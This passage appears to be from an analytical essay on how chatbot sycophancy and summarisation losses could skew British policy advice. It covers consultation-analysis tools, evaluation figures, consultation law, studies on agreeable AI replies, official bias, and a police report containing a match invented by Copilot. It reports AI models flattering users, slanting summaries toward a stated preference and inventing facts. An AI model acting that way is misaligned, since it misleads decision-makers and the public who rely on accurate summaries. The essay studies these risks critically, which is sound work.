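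0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

Each summary looks fairly reliable, yet the caveat is more likely than not to be lost before it reaches the minister. This can happen even if nobody involved favoured the charge. Random losses would remove favourable findings just as often, so the minister would be poorly informed but not pushed in either direction.

If the steps share a cue, the summaries no longer lose findings at random. Suppose all four prompts mention that the minister announced the charge, and each summary keeps a favourable finding with probability 0.9 and an unfavourable one with probability 0.6. After four steps, a favourable finding remains with probability 0.9⁴ (about 0.66) and an unfavourable one with probability 0.6⁴ (about 0.13). If the review contained equal numbers of each, the minister would see about five favourable findings for every unfavourable one, even though each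 summary keeps favourable findings at only 1.5 times the rate of unfavourable ones.

A shared cue can also hide the problem from anyone who looks at averages. Suppose half of all submissions carry the cue and keep caveats with probability 0.6 at each step, while the other half have no cue and lose none. The average is still 0.8 a step, but about 56 percent of caveats now reach the minister, up from 41 percent in the first calculation. The department seems to be doing better even though all the losses fall on submissions where the minister already had a preferred option, and only 13 percent of the caveats in those submissions get through.

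Real summaries don't quite match either calculation. In *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026), a model passed a short news article about library repairs along a chain of 100 steps, with an instruction at each step to share the important parts. Of 26 details, including names, figures, quotations and hedges, about nine survived on average. Most of the losses came in the first 20 steps, after which the text hardly changed. Names and places tended to last, while hedges and details of the evidence disappeared early. When another experiment in the paper passed on competing political arguments, the strong ones survived and weaker but valid ones disappeared. Caveats in a submission may be lost in the same way, because they often look like the weaker argument at first sight.

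Belem and colleagues found a similar dependence between steps. A small Claude model raised the certainty of 20 percent of medical sentences on the first rewording and had raised 40 percent by the fifth. The figure would have been 67 percent if each rewording had an independent 20 percent chance of raising a sentence's certainty and no sentence ever reverted. Some sentences seem more likely to change than others. For scientific findings, most of the change came at the first step. Officials with time to check only one summary against its source should therefore probably choose the first, which is also the only one anyone can compare directly with the evidence review.

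Neither of these experiments included a cue, so the three-to-two slant is still an assumption. People lose caveats too. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that the media inflate around 30 percent of scientific findings. A chain of four busy officials without chatbots might do no better than 0.8 a step, though they would probably at least drop different caveats.

### The difficulty of tracing advice to a chatbot

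It is hard to prove that a decision came from a chatbot, even when it looks that way. In the best-known case, observers matched the US tariffs of April 2025 to a formula that several chatbots gave for solving trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch thinks the administration probably took the formula from a chatbot, but nobody can prove it.

The match between the tariff formula and the chatbots' answers is weaker evidence that officials used a chatbot than it first appears. It supports that conclusion only to the extent that it would be more likely if officials had used a chatbot than if they had not. The formula is very simple, so an economist in a hurry might also have written it down. Officials and chatbots could both have taken it from the same earlier writing on trade, since models learn from published work. Observers also questioned the chatbots after the announcement, when some chatbots might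 have been able to find news coverage of the tariffs online. Each of these explanations predicts the same match, so it does little to decide between them.

If officials did ask a chatbot how to "solve" trade deficits, their question already assumed that deficits were a problem. The published tariffs cannot show whether that assumption shaped the policy or whether officials had already chosen the policy when they wrote the question. The prompts and early drafts might, if they show who typed what and when.

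## Summaries of public consultations

The British government runs around 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Traditionally, officials read a sample, agree on a list of recurring points, called themes, and then mark which themes each response raises. In a consultation on charging for missed appointments, one theme might be the cost of collecting the charge. The work can take months and often relies on consultants, who charge up to £100,000 per consultation, according to the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*.

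The Incubator, which also built Redbox, has a tool called Consult that does much of the work of summarising a consultation in hours. Consult runs a fixed series of prompts instead of a chat, so officials have fewer chances to mention what the minister wants. The Incubator is still testing Consult on a small number of live consultations and plans a wider release in 2027.

### From responses to a summary

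The Incubator belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). According to DSIT's *Consult*, an official record of the tool, the model first expands each consultation question with context, typically from a detailed summary of the consultation's aims. A cue is most likely to enter at this step. If the aims describe a charge that will stop patients wasting appointments, the expanded question may repeat that description, which may then be part of the model's input when it sorts the responses. The context is useful because consultations are full of acronyms and legal terms, but it only has to define those terms and can leave out the government's hopes for the policy.

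Anyone can download ThemeFinder, the software behind Consult, and write their own system prompt for it. The example prompt in the Incubator for AI's *ThemeFinder* describes the task only as analysing survey responses about a software package. A department could write an equally neutral prompt, or one that mentions "the minister's plan to cut waste".

Next, the model labels each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. A cue could greatly affect how it labels a conditional response, such as "Fine, provided you exempt people on benefits", but should have little effect on how it labels a plain yes or no.

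The model then extracts themes from batches of responses and merges similar themes into a shorter list. A model influenced by the government's aims might keep "deters poorer patients" as a separate theme, or it might merge it into "practical concerns", so that every response still had a theme but the minister would never notice that concern.

After merging, the model rewords the themes to remove any sign of approval or disapproval, so "the charge is unfair" might become "fairness of the charge". Neutral labels are less likely to act as cues in later steps. They also hide which side people took, since people who think the charge is fair now share a theme with people who think it is unfair. A summary is of little use unless it combines the theme with the agree or disagree label.

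Officials can edit the list of themes before the model uses it, and may themselves introduce the minister's preference. A similar tool at the Department for Transport, CAT, lets reviewers remove themes they consider unimportant for policy, according to the department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025). This is reasonable, but an official who has spent a year working on the charge may consider objections to it unimportant.

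The model then assigns each response to any themes it raises and gives reasons. Here too, a cue could influence the model's decision in doubtful cases. Counting the assignments is arithmetic, so cues can't affect it, but someone has to decide what to count. Finally, officials write the report. If they ask a chatbot to draft it and mention the minister's view, that view becomes a cue, even if there were none in the earlier steps.

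### A thousand responses and two majorities

Suppose 1,000 people respond to the consultation on charging for missed appointments: 300 support the charge, 350 oppose it, and 350 support it only on conditions, such as an exemption for people on low incomes. If the model counts the conditional responses as support, 65 percent are in favour. If it counts them as opposition to the charge as proposed, 70 percent are against.

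Both summaries would pass a check, because every response is real, the quotations are accurate and the numbers add up. An official who reread twenty of the conditional responses could defend counting each one as either support or opposition. "Yes, if you exempt people on benefits" could count as support because it begins with yes, or as opposition because the proposal does not exempt them. Yet the public backs the charge by nearly two to one in one summary and rejects it by more than two to one in the other.

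Margins of error do not show whether the Department for Transport's tool has labelled responses correctly. The tool calculates them by repeatedly resampling the responses it has already labelled. For 65 percent of 1,000 responses, this would give a range of roughly 62 to 68 percent. If the correct figure were 30 percent, resampling would not reveal the error, because every sample reuses the same labels.

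Counting conditional support as support is misleading, but it is sycophantic only if the model would count the same 350 people as opponents for a minister who disliked the charge. A summary can avoid this by reporting all three groups and listing the conditions. Canada.ca's *AI-assisted feedback analysis*, guidance on comments about government websites, advises teams to define counting rules and verify the counts. Choosing the rule before seeing any responses prevents officials from choosing it for the result it gives.

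The Independent Water Commission (2025), which reviewed the regulation of water companies in England and Wales, received 50,114 responses, of which 48,345 came through four campaigns. Campaign responses would have decided most results if all responses had been counted together, but leaving them out would have ignored nearly everyone who wrote in. The commission combined campaign answers with the rest only where the questions matched, and reported the other campaign answers separately. Its experts individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and other organisations.

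### How closely the tools match people

Evaluators usually report an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines the share of the tool's themes that a reviewer accepts with the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool found. If the reviewer marks a response with "cost" and "fairness" and the tool marks only "cost", the first share is 1 and the second is 0.5. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 / (1/1 + 1/0.5), or about 0.67.

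Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, tested Consult on a Scottish Government consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures, which drew responses from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations. Six expert reviewers divided the responses between them and corrected the themes that Consult had assigned. The Incubator for AI then tested Consult on the water commission's call for evidence and on a DWP consultation about reforming health and disability benefits. In the DWP test, 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to individual questions (Incubator for AI, *Consult Evaluation*, 2025). The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* gives the figures for the water test.

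The Department for Transport evaluated its tool in two ways. In a blind test, people and the tool independently assigned themes to the same consultation responses. In a live test, people corrected the tool's work.

| Test | F1, tool and people | F1, two people or groups | Reviewers saw the tool's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish Government | 0.76 | 0.81, from an earlier test | Yes |
| Water commission | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 | Yes |
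| DWP | 0.82 | 0.71 | Yes |
| Transport, blind | 0.75 | Not given as F1 | No |
| Transport, live | 0.93 | Not given as F1 | Yes |

In the water and DWP tests, Consult agreed with reviewers more than the reviewers agreed with one another, and the government concluded that it was at least as accurate as people. The design of the tests makes this result much less impressive. Suppose two reviewers independently correct the same draft, and each leaves 80 percent of it alone. Both will leave the same 64 percent alone (0.8 × 0.8), and they will seldom make identical changes to the rest. Each therefore agrees with the draft about 80 percent of the time, but with the other reviewer only slightly more than 64 percent. The draft looks better than a person, although nobody has measured what either reviewer would have written from scratch.

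The DWP figures fit this pattern. Reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73 percent of responses, and pairs of reviewers gave identical themes for 65 percent. For the water commission, the government compared how often Consult matched at least one of two groups (83 percent) with how often the groups matched each other (55 percent). This comparison is unfair because Consult had two chances to match. The Incubator for AI's *Insights* reports that reviewers made no changes for 64 to 69 percent of responses, which is the better figure to compare with the 55 percent.

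People may also accept a suggestion they would not have made themselves. The Department for Transport calls this anchoring and acknowledges it as a risk in its live test. Its two tests used different questions, so anchoring may explain only part of the gap between 0.75 and 0.93. The blind test is the best evidence that these tools work, and it is fairly encouraging. On questions where the department had also compared people with one another, the tool's answers generally matched people's at least as well as people's answers matched each other. Consult did less well in an earlier blind-style test, matching a senior adviser's themes 62 percent of the time, compared with 70 to 73 percent for two other advisers.

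The tools have more trouble identifying points that a list of themes leaves out. The Scottish reviewers used the label "Other" 793 times for responses that made a point outside the agreed themes, and Consult used it 47 times. Some of the 793 were mistakes or recorded disapproval, and reviewers later found that many of the points had been on Consult's original long list, before the final merging. In the blind test, the transport tool found 124 of the 165 themes that people had found. In the DWP test, reviewers marked only 4.5 percent of responses as raising something outside the list, and they added themes to Consult's assignments almost three times as often as they removed them.

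Makinson and colleagues argue that such errors had a negligible effect on which themes ranked highest, and for most themes they are right. But in one question they used as an example, Consult assigned 318 responses to the leading theme and 277 to the second, while reviewers assigned 250 and 329. The two themes only swapped places, but that would have changed which point a submission reported as the most common.

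The savings are large, though people still do much of the work. For the water commission, Consult took about two hours and cost £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. In Scotland, reviewers took a median of 23 seconds to check each response, but they found agreeing on the themes so demanding that Makinson and colleagues think the process would be unsustainable for future consultations. The Department for Transport estimates that its tool cuts the cost and time of responding to a medium-sized consultation by 50 to 70 percent.

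### Lost views and stated preferences

None of these tests varied the department's stated preference, so they cannot show whether the tools are sycophantic. The DWP consultation would have been a good place to vary it, because the government was proposing the reforms and many disabled people had reason to fear them. The Incubator checked for bias there by comparing results for respondents who did and did not report a disability. The F1 scores were almost identical, at 0.819 and 0.815. This suggests that Consult handles both groups' responses equally well, but a tool that slanted everyone's responses towards the government's plan could get the same result.

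The Incubator also tried Consult on responses to a campaign that asked how losing Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, would affect people's lives. Consult's F1 scores were about 0.46 and 0.42 against two reviewers, who scored only 0.48 against each other. In a second round with one reviewer, Consult scored 0.86. The Incubator found this encouraging but did not explain the increase, which makes the second score hard to trust.

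Models can underrepresent some views for reasons unrelated to anyone's preference. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) gave models 1,000 opinions to summarise and found that every model's summaries were less representative of people who considered their own view a minority one. On a question about tariffs, the researchers attributed this to the scarcity of minority responses. A model that overlooks a view because it is rare would do so whichever side the view helped, so this is not sycophancy. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) raises a similar concern that models summarising debates use long texts unevenly and may neglect the middle. The transport tool shuffles the responses to reduce this problem. It also searches separately for "golden insights", points that few people raise but that matter for policy.

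There seems to be no published study of whether consultation summaries follow a preference stated in the prompt. Fu and colleagues' experiments give some reason to worry that they do, since the models left out one side's facts more often when the prompt revealed the reader's politics. Those models were writing commentary, however, and answers to narrow questions such as "Does this response mention cost?" are probably harder to slant. Assigning agree or disagree labels and merging themes leave more room for judgement. A department could test both steps cheaply by running the same responses with the stated aim reversed, since processing 50,000 responses costs £240.

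### Why a department might still prefer the tools

Officials who analyse responses by hand serve the same minister and know what that minister wants. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) suggests that their analysis plausibly loses information and is biased too, because people cannot reliably process so much text. In DSIT's early test, the two advisers made procedural errors on 29 of 1,200 responses, such as skipping one or putting a label in the wrong place. They agreed on themes only 62 percent of the time. For large consultations, people sometimes analyse only a sample of the responses, whereas the tools process all of them.

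One Scottish reviewer liked that the themes came from the responses, so that officials were "not projecting your own preconceived ideas". This is a fair point in favour of Consult, and possibly the strongest reason not to worry about sycophancy here. An official who expects complaints about cost will find them, whereas a model given no cue has not been primed to find particular complaints about this policy.

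Consistency helps if the rule is a good one. Six officials would probably divide the 350 conditional responses between support and opposition, and their errors would partly cancel out. A tool that treats all 350 the same way gives a more consistent result but possibly a less accurate one. However, someone can find and fix the tool's error in an afternoon, because it records how it labelled each response and, for themes, why. Few people could later reconstruct the officials' reasoning. An outside auditor would need the context and system prompt as well as the labels, since the context or prompt might contain a cue that influenced the labelling.

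Members of the public seem fairly comfortable with this use of AI. When the Incubator and the charity Nesta discussed Consult with 144 people, they found strong support, and participants welcomed the human checks. The UK government has promised that officials will always review the themes and how responses are sorted into them, but how much they will check is less certain. The Scottish reviewers did not want to go through every response again. The Department for Transport thinks a formal check of the assignments should be optional, and would rather people spent their time on the themes and on reading responses for the final report.

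### The duty to consider responses

Under English law, a minister may introduce a charge even if 70 percent of respondents to a consultation oppose it, but the consultation must be fair. In *R v Brent London Borough Council, ex parte Gunning*, a 1985 case about school closures, the High Court accepted four requirements, now known as the Gunning principles. A public body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage, give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, allow them adequate time, and conscientiously take their responses into account before it decides.

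The Supreme Court endorsed these principles in *R (Moseley) v Haringey London Borough Council* (2014). Haringey had consulted residents on reducing council tax support for poorer households after central government cut its funding. Its consultation document implied that the council had to pass on the cut, and did not discuss alternatives such as raising council tax or using reserves. The court held the consultation unlawful because residents could not respond properly without knowing about those alternatives and why the council had rejected them.

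Moseley concerned what the council told residents, not how it summarised their replies. But a misleading consultation document could also distort the summary if officials gave it to a tool like Consult as context. A model told that the only question was how to share out the cut might treat "raise council tax instead" as irrelevant and leave out replies from the few residents who thought of that alternative themselves.

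A skewed summary mainly threatens the fourth principle. Ministers may rely on officials' summaries instead of reading every response. However, the Court of Appeal held in 2005, in a case brought by the National Association of Health Stores, that a minister does not legally know something merely because officials know it. A minister who reads only that 65 percent support the charge has not considered the conditions that 350 people attached to their support. A court would ask how important the missing material was, so ranking a theme fifth instead of fourth would hardly matter, but omitting a condition that changed the answer for a third of respondents probably would. Saying that the model left it out and nobody meant to mislead would be a poor defence.

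DSIT acknowledges legal concerns about using AI while ensuring that "all responses" are "appropriately read and considered", and says it is working through those concerns with lawyers. Processing every response may not count as considering it. When DSIT used ThemeFinder on 800 responses about digital inclusion, officials still had to read all of them to write the full report. Few departments will read 50,000 responses, so most will depend on the summary and on the context they gave the model. If that context described the charge as settled policy, a claimant could also use it to argue that the minister had decided before consulting, in breach of the first principle.

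## Whether officials notice answers that merely agree with them

Officials have little reason to suspect a sycophantic answer, because it matches what they or the minister already thought, and they can't correct it unless they suspect it. Any judgement on premise 3, that officials do not reliably notice the shift towards agreement, has to combine experiments on how people react to such answers, the most detailed of which concern quarrels in people's private lives, with experiments on officials, the best of which involve no chatbot.

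### Agreeable advice about personal disputes

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first compared 11 models with people. On about 3,000 general requests for advice, people endorsed what the user had done or planned 39 percent of the time, and the models did so far more often. The researchers then selected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were at fault. The forum had ruled against the poster in every selected case, but the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of them. The headline figure is that models affirmed users 49 percent more often than people did. This seems to be a difference in percentage points, because the human rate on the forum posts was zero by design and a percentage increase from zero can't be calculated.

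Three experiments with 2,405 Americans measured how agreement affects the person who receives it. In two of them, about 1,600 people imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people had an eight-turn conversation with a chatbot about a real conflict from their past.

People the chatbot agreed with felt more certain that they were in the right, by 62 and 43 percent in the imagined disputes and 25 percent in the real ones. They were also 10 to 28 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the replies 9 to 15 percent higher for quality. They also trusted the chatbot 6 to 9 percent more and were 13 percent more willing to return to it, in the experiments that reported these figures.

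Participants in these experiments often called the sycophantic models "objective", "fair" or "honest". But each participant saw only one kind of reply, so the experiments don't quite establish that people could not tell sycophantic answers from objective ones, though popular accounts, apparently including Schneier's, report this. The comparison model wasn't balanced either. According to Scientific American, the researchers told it to be critical but polite, so some of the difference in trust may reflect a dislike of being criticised.

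Cheng and colleagues had no neutral reply for comparison, and they found that people often read neutral replies as quiet approval. In policy work, too, a summary that sets out the evidence on charging for missed appointments without giving a verdict may still make a supporter of the charge feel confirmed in their view.

In one experiment, researchers told half the participants that a reply came from a person and the other half that it came from an AI. Participants who thought it came from an AI trusted the source less and thought the advice was worse, but the reply swayed them just as much. Britain's draft guidance required staff to disclose their use of AI, and this result suggests that disclosure alone will not make a minister correct for a slant in the advice.

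The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. In a submission, the equivalent would be leaving out the patients whom the charge deters. The comparison is imperfect, because an official assessing a charge isn't defending their own conduct and can look up the evidence. But an official who has worked on the charge for a year may well feel that it is partly theirs.

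### Policy professionals and an unwelcome table

Officials can misread evidence that conflicts with their views even when they can see all of it. Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, surveyed 2,878 staff of the World Bank and the Department for International Development (DFID), then Britain's aid ministry. Most of them saw the following figures from a fictional study of minimum wages and had to choose the conclusion the figures supported.

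| | Incomes of the poorest 40% rose | Incomes of the poorest 40% fell |
|---|---|---|
| Localities that raised the minimum wage | 223 | 75 |
| Localities that left it unchanged | 107 | 21 |

Incomes rose in 75 percent of the localities that raised the minimum wage (223 of 298) and in 84 percent of those that did not (107 of 128), so the study counts against the policy. Readers who look only at the 223 may conclude that the policy helped. Other participants saw the column headings swapped, which made the opposite conclusion correct. A fifth of the staff saw the same numbers presented as a trial of a skin cream.

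Sixty-five percent of staff read the skin cream table correctly, but 45 percent read the minimum-wage table correctly, which is worse than chance. That gap alone doesn't prove bias, because the skin cream study was an experiment and the minimum-wage study was not, so the two questions differed in more than their politics. The better evidence is how answers varied with staff's views on inequality, which they rated on a ten-point scale from wanting more equal incomes to wanting larger differences. Each step towards larger differences made staff about 1.4 percentage points more likely to read the minimum-wage table correctly when it counted against minimum wages, and 1.6 points less likely when it supported them, or roughly 13 or 14 points across the whole scale. Views on inequality made no difference to how staff read the skin cream table.

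These people had the complete figures in front of them. A sycophantic summary makes the mistake easier because it gives readers the conclusion they expect and no reason to do the division. Dercon (2016) cautioned in *From Biased Bureaucrats to Mindful Mandarins* that the results mean only that using evidence well is hard, not that organisations are biased. Organisations have reviewers as well as drafters, though the reviewers may share the drafters' views.

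A second experiment in the survey suggests a subtler form of sycophancy. Staff chose between two treatments for a disease expected to infect 12,000 people. One would certainly save 4,000, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. The gamble was chosen by 22 percent of staff when the options were described by how many people would be saved, and by 65 percent when they were described by how many would die. Both descriptions were accurate, so if a chatbot picked whichever wording suited the minister, it could change an official's recommendation without making a false statement for the official to notice.

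Banuri and colleagues then tested whether discussion helps. At a staff retreat, 81 DFID economists answered the questions alone in the morning, and in the afternoon 39 pairs discussed the same questions and answered again. Accuracy on the minimum-wage table rose by 12 percent, though some of the gain may have come from seeing the question twice. Discussion did not reduce the effect of describing outcomes as deaths instead of lives saved.

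Their explanation is that discussion works when a problem has a right answer that everyone recognises once somebody points it out. Spotting a missing study is partly that kind of problem. If one official mentions that charges deterred poorer patients elsewhere, a colleague will see that the submission should include it. But if both have read only the chatbot's summary, neither can bring it up.

### Automation bias and selective adherence

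Two habits could stop an official from catching a chatbot's mistake. The first is automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output with too little scrutiny because a machine produced it. It lets through errors of any kind. The second is selective adherence, which means following a machine's advice mainly when it matches what one already believes. An official with this habit misses errors that agree with them, which are the kind that sycophancy produces.

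Some invented figures show why the difference matters. Suppose an official with automation bias misses 80 percent of a chatbot's errors, whichever side the errors favour, while an official with selective adherence misses 80 percent of the errors that suit their view but only 20 percent of those that go against it.

| Errors missed out of 100 | Chatbot whose errors split 50–50 | Sycophantic chatbot: 90 errors suit the official, 10 do not |
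|---|---|---|
| Official with automation bias | 80 | 80 |
| Official with selective adherence | 50 | 74 |

If a department tested its staff by planting errors at random, an official with selective adherence would catch half of them and seem fairly vigilant. With a sycophantic chatbot, the same official catches about a quarter of the errors, and 72 of the 74 they miss favour their own side. Training that warns staff to distrust machines targets the wrong habit, because this official already distrusts the chatbot whenever it disagrees with them.

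In two experiments in the Netherlands, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave participants a prediction of how well teachers would perform, which contradicted other evidence about those teachers. They told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904, had the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and the source of the prediction made no significant difference.

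A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither habit. It took place shortly after a national scandal over childcare benefits, in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm that discriminated against some families. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had put officials on their guard.

This is probably the best evidence against premise 3, but it has limits. The test for automation bias compared trust in a machine with trust in an expert, so it would not detect people who accepted both too readily. The test for selective adherence concerned an ethnic stereotype, which Dutch officials had just learned from the scandal to watch for. Such awareness can help. Banuri and colleagues cite research on American basketball referees, whose bias in favour of their own group disappeared after the media reported it. Officials have had no comparable warning about answers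 that suit their minister, and few would be as ashamed of giving such an answer as of discriminating.

For *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed front-line public servants about how they used algorithmic decision tools. They most often combined the tool with their own judgement. Some ignored it, and few deferred to it. This is reassuring if the tool's errors are unrelated to the user's opinion. But an official who combines their own judgement with a sycophantic answer may be counting the same judgement twice.

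None of this research involved chatbots, and a fixed prediction about a teacher, unlike a chatbot's answer, cannot adapt to the person reading it. The closest experiment with a language model is Conlon and Schwardmann's, in which a chatbot that favoured each user's side still brought opposing users closer together. Agreement did less harm there than in the personal disputes, perhaps because the tasks were more factual and involved less pride.

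### The Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban

In October 2025 Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, which advises on the safety of sports grounds, decided that fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should get no tickets for a match at Aston Villa on 6 November. West Midlands Police had recommended this. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) describes the faults the chief inspector of constabulary found in the evidence behind that recommendation.

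The police gave the group a written report on 24 October. It described a match against West Ham United on 9 November 2023 as Maccabi's most recent in Britain. No such match took place. The chief constable told inspectors that the force had not used AI to prepare the report, but another interviewee said clearly that the claim about the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot.

Cooke listed seven other inaccuracies in the report. Most were about disorder around the November 2024 match between Maccabi and Ajax in Amsterdam.

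| Claim in the police report | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch police said 1,200 |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan went into a canal, apparently thrown by members of a pro-Palestinian group |
| Maccabi fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | Official Dutch reports contain one report of an assault on one driver |
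| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing |

All four errors made the visiting fans look more dangerous. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced what the police put in their assessments and how strongly they presented them. The inspectorate defines confirmation bias as a tendency to interpret new information as confirming what one already believes (Jacques, 2026, *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*). Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism played any part in the recommendation.

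MPs agreed that the force had shown confirmation bias. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) adds that, according to confidential evidence, some of the key claims about Amsterdam also originated in a query to Copilot. Senior officers later repeated this inaccurate information to the advisory group and the committee. The Jerusalem Post reports that the committee found the force readily accepted evidence that reinforced its assumptions, but not contradictory information from authoritative sources. This is close to selective adherence, although the finding covers all the force's sources, not just the chatbot.

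Copilot invented a match, but nobody has shown that this error was sycophantic. To show that, someone would have to remove any cue to the answer officers wanted from the original query and see whether Copilot still produced the match. If the query asked for examples of trouble caused by Maccabi fans, for instance, the test could ask for a list of the club's recent fixtures instead. Copilot may not have been sycophantic at all, and officers may have supplied all of the slant themselves.

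The group did not give the invented match as its reason for the original ban either. It decided on the ban on 16 October, at a meeting where the police did not mention the match, although Cooke thinks the commanders would already have had in mind the inaccuracies that later appeared in the report. The report came eight days after that meeting, when the chair wanted the group to consider the issue afresh.

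Several people could have caught the error. The silver commander prepared the report with approval from the most senior level of the force. The officer in charge of intelligence for the match did not help prepare it, and some of the material never went through the force's intelligence unit. In August 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) announced that it was investigating the former chief constable, three officers and a member of staff. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. A senior officer allegedly failed to ensure that the report was accurate, and the former chief constable may have failed to ensure that it was scrutinised enough. The IOPC had not decided whether anyone had a case to answer.

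The force suspended its officers' use of Copilot. Police Oracle's *Police chief ‘absolutely determined’ to learn lessons from Maccabi away fans ban* (2026) reports that the suspension was still in place that March. The suspension prevents further fabrications by Copilot, but it does not make officers less ready to believe whatever fits their assessment.

For premise 3, the case is worrying mainly because the error was so easy to check, as anyone can look up whether a football match took place. A summary that reported only true incidents, but chose the ones that made the fans look dangerous, would have been much harder to catch. Still, this is one case, and it became known because journalists and MPs pursued it, whereas there is no inquiry when an official notices that a chatbot has invented something and deletes it.

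### Whether training, knowledge and time protect officials

Civil servants could fairly reply that their situation differs from that of volunteers discussing a quarrel with a chatbot. They know their subjects, their profession trains them to weigh evidence, and they have time to check important decisions. Some of the research supports them. Agreement affected people's certainty least when they discussed their own disputes, which they knew far better than the imagined ones, though the live chat may also have made a difference. The Dutch civil servants resisted a bias that members of the public had shown. In the World Bank and DFID survey, staff with economics degrees were about 7 percentage points more likely than others to read the tables correctly.

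The economists' training made them better at reading tables, but their accuracy did not fall significantly less than their colleagues' when the subject changed from skin cream to minimum wages, where the results could be unwelcome. Staff who worked on poverty, the subject of the minimum-wage question, did no better than anyone else. Banuri and colleagues also cite a study by Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu, who found that economists' political leanings predicted the estimates they later published on questions such as how people respond to taxes, even though these economists were specialists who had months to work on each paper.

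The treatment question gave a similar result. Changing the wording from lives saved to deaths moved 43 percent of policy professionals to the gamble, compared with 50 percent of students in the original 1981 experiment. The two experiments differed slightly, so the professionals' small advantage may not be real.

These tests do not measure the kind of knowledge that would help most against sycophancy. Nothing was missing from the table, so no one could do better by remembering something that should have been there, such as the study of poorer patients.

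None of these experiments varied how much time people had. More time would presumably help those who used it to read the original evidence, but officials often turn to a chatbot because they don't have that time. Higher stakes might also help. Banuri and colleagues expected that paying people for correct answers would improve accuracy overall, but were not sure it would remove the gap in accuracy between welcome and unwelcome evidence.

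Premise 3 is therefore plausible for omissions that suit the official's own view, but much less so for errors that contradict that view or concern facts a specialist remembers. The evidence doesn't supply a rate, so the opening calculation's assumption that drafters miss 80 percent of slanted conclusions is still a guess. A department could measure the rate fairly cheaply by asking officials for their view of a policy, then giving them summaries that each leave out one important finding, and counting how many ask about it. The missing finding would sometimes support the official's view and sometimes oppose it.

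## Groupthink and shared reliance on one model

If a drafter misses what a chatbot left out, the colleagues and senior officials who read the submission next may still restore it. Premise 4 is that they don't do so reliably. To restore a missing finding, a reader has to know something the drafter doesn't and be willing to say it. People often call a failure to do this groupthink, though the theory of groupthink covers less than the everyday term does, and the evidence for it is weaker than its fame suggests.

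### Janis's theory

The psychologist Irving Janis introduced groupthink in a magazine article in 1971 and developed it in later books. He used the term for the way people think in close-knit groups when their "strivings for unanimity override their motivation to realistically appraise" the alternatives. Janis compared four failures of American foreign policy (the lack of defences at Pearl Harbor, the advance into North Korea, the Bay of Pigs invasion and the escalation in Vietnam) with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. He later added the Watergate cover-up.

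In groupthink theory, certain conditions lead group members to seek agreement. This produces the symptoms of groupthink, which lead to faults in the decision. The table follows the account in *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993).

| Prior conditions | Symptoms | Faults in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| A cohesive group | Illusion of invulnerability | Incomplete survey of alternatives |
| Insulation from outsiders | Belief in the group's own morality | Incomplete survey of objectives |
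| No tradition of impartial leadership | Collective rationalisation of warnings | No re-examination of the preferred choice |
| No norms requiring methodical procedures | Stereotyped views of opponents | No re-examination of rejected alternatives |
| Members with similar backgrounds and ideology | Self-censorship | Poor search for information |
| Stress from an outside threat, with little hope of a better solution than the leader's | Illusion of unanimity | Bias in processing information |
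| Temporarily low self-esteem, from recent failures, a very hard task or a moral dilemma | Pressure on dissenters | No contingency plans |
| | Self-appointed "mindguards" who keep bad news out | |

Janis thought cohesion was necessary for groupthink but not sufficient. He also insisted that observers use the word only when they find practically all the symptoms, as well as the prior conditions and the faults in decision-making. A team working on charges for missed appointments would seldom qualify. Its members may like one another and all know what the minister wants, but they are not under the kind of stress Janis had in mind. Premise 4 therefore has to rely on parts of the theory that can be supported on their own.

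### What survives of it

Aldag and Fuller found that no study had tested the whole groupthink model or produced results that all agreed with it. Most of the support came from case studies of known disasters. People who know that a decision ended badly tend to infer that the group made it badly, and a researcher who looks only at disasters cannot tell which habits distinguish groups that fail from groups that succeed. The psychologist Won-Woo Park tested 23 of the theory's predictions in an experiment published in 2000. According to *Groupthink* (Aldag, 2022), two held and seven came out significantly in the opposite direction.

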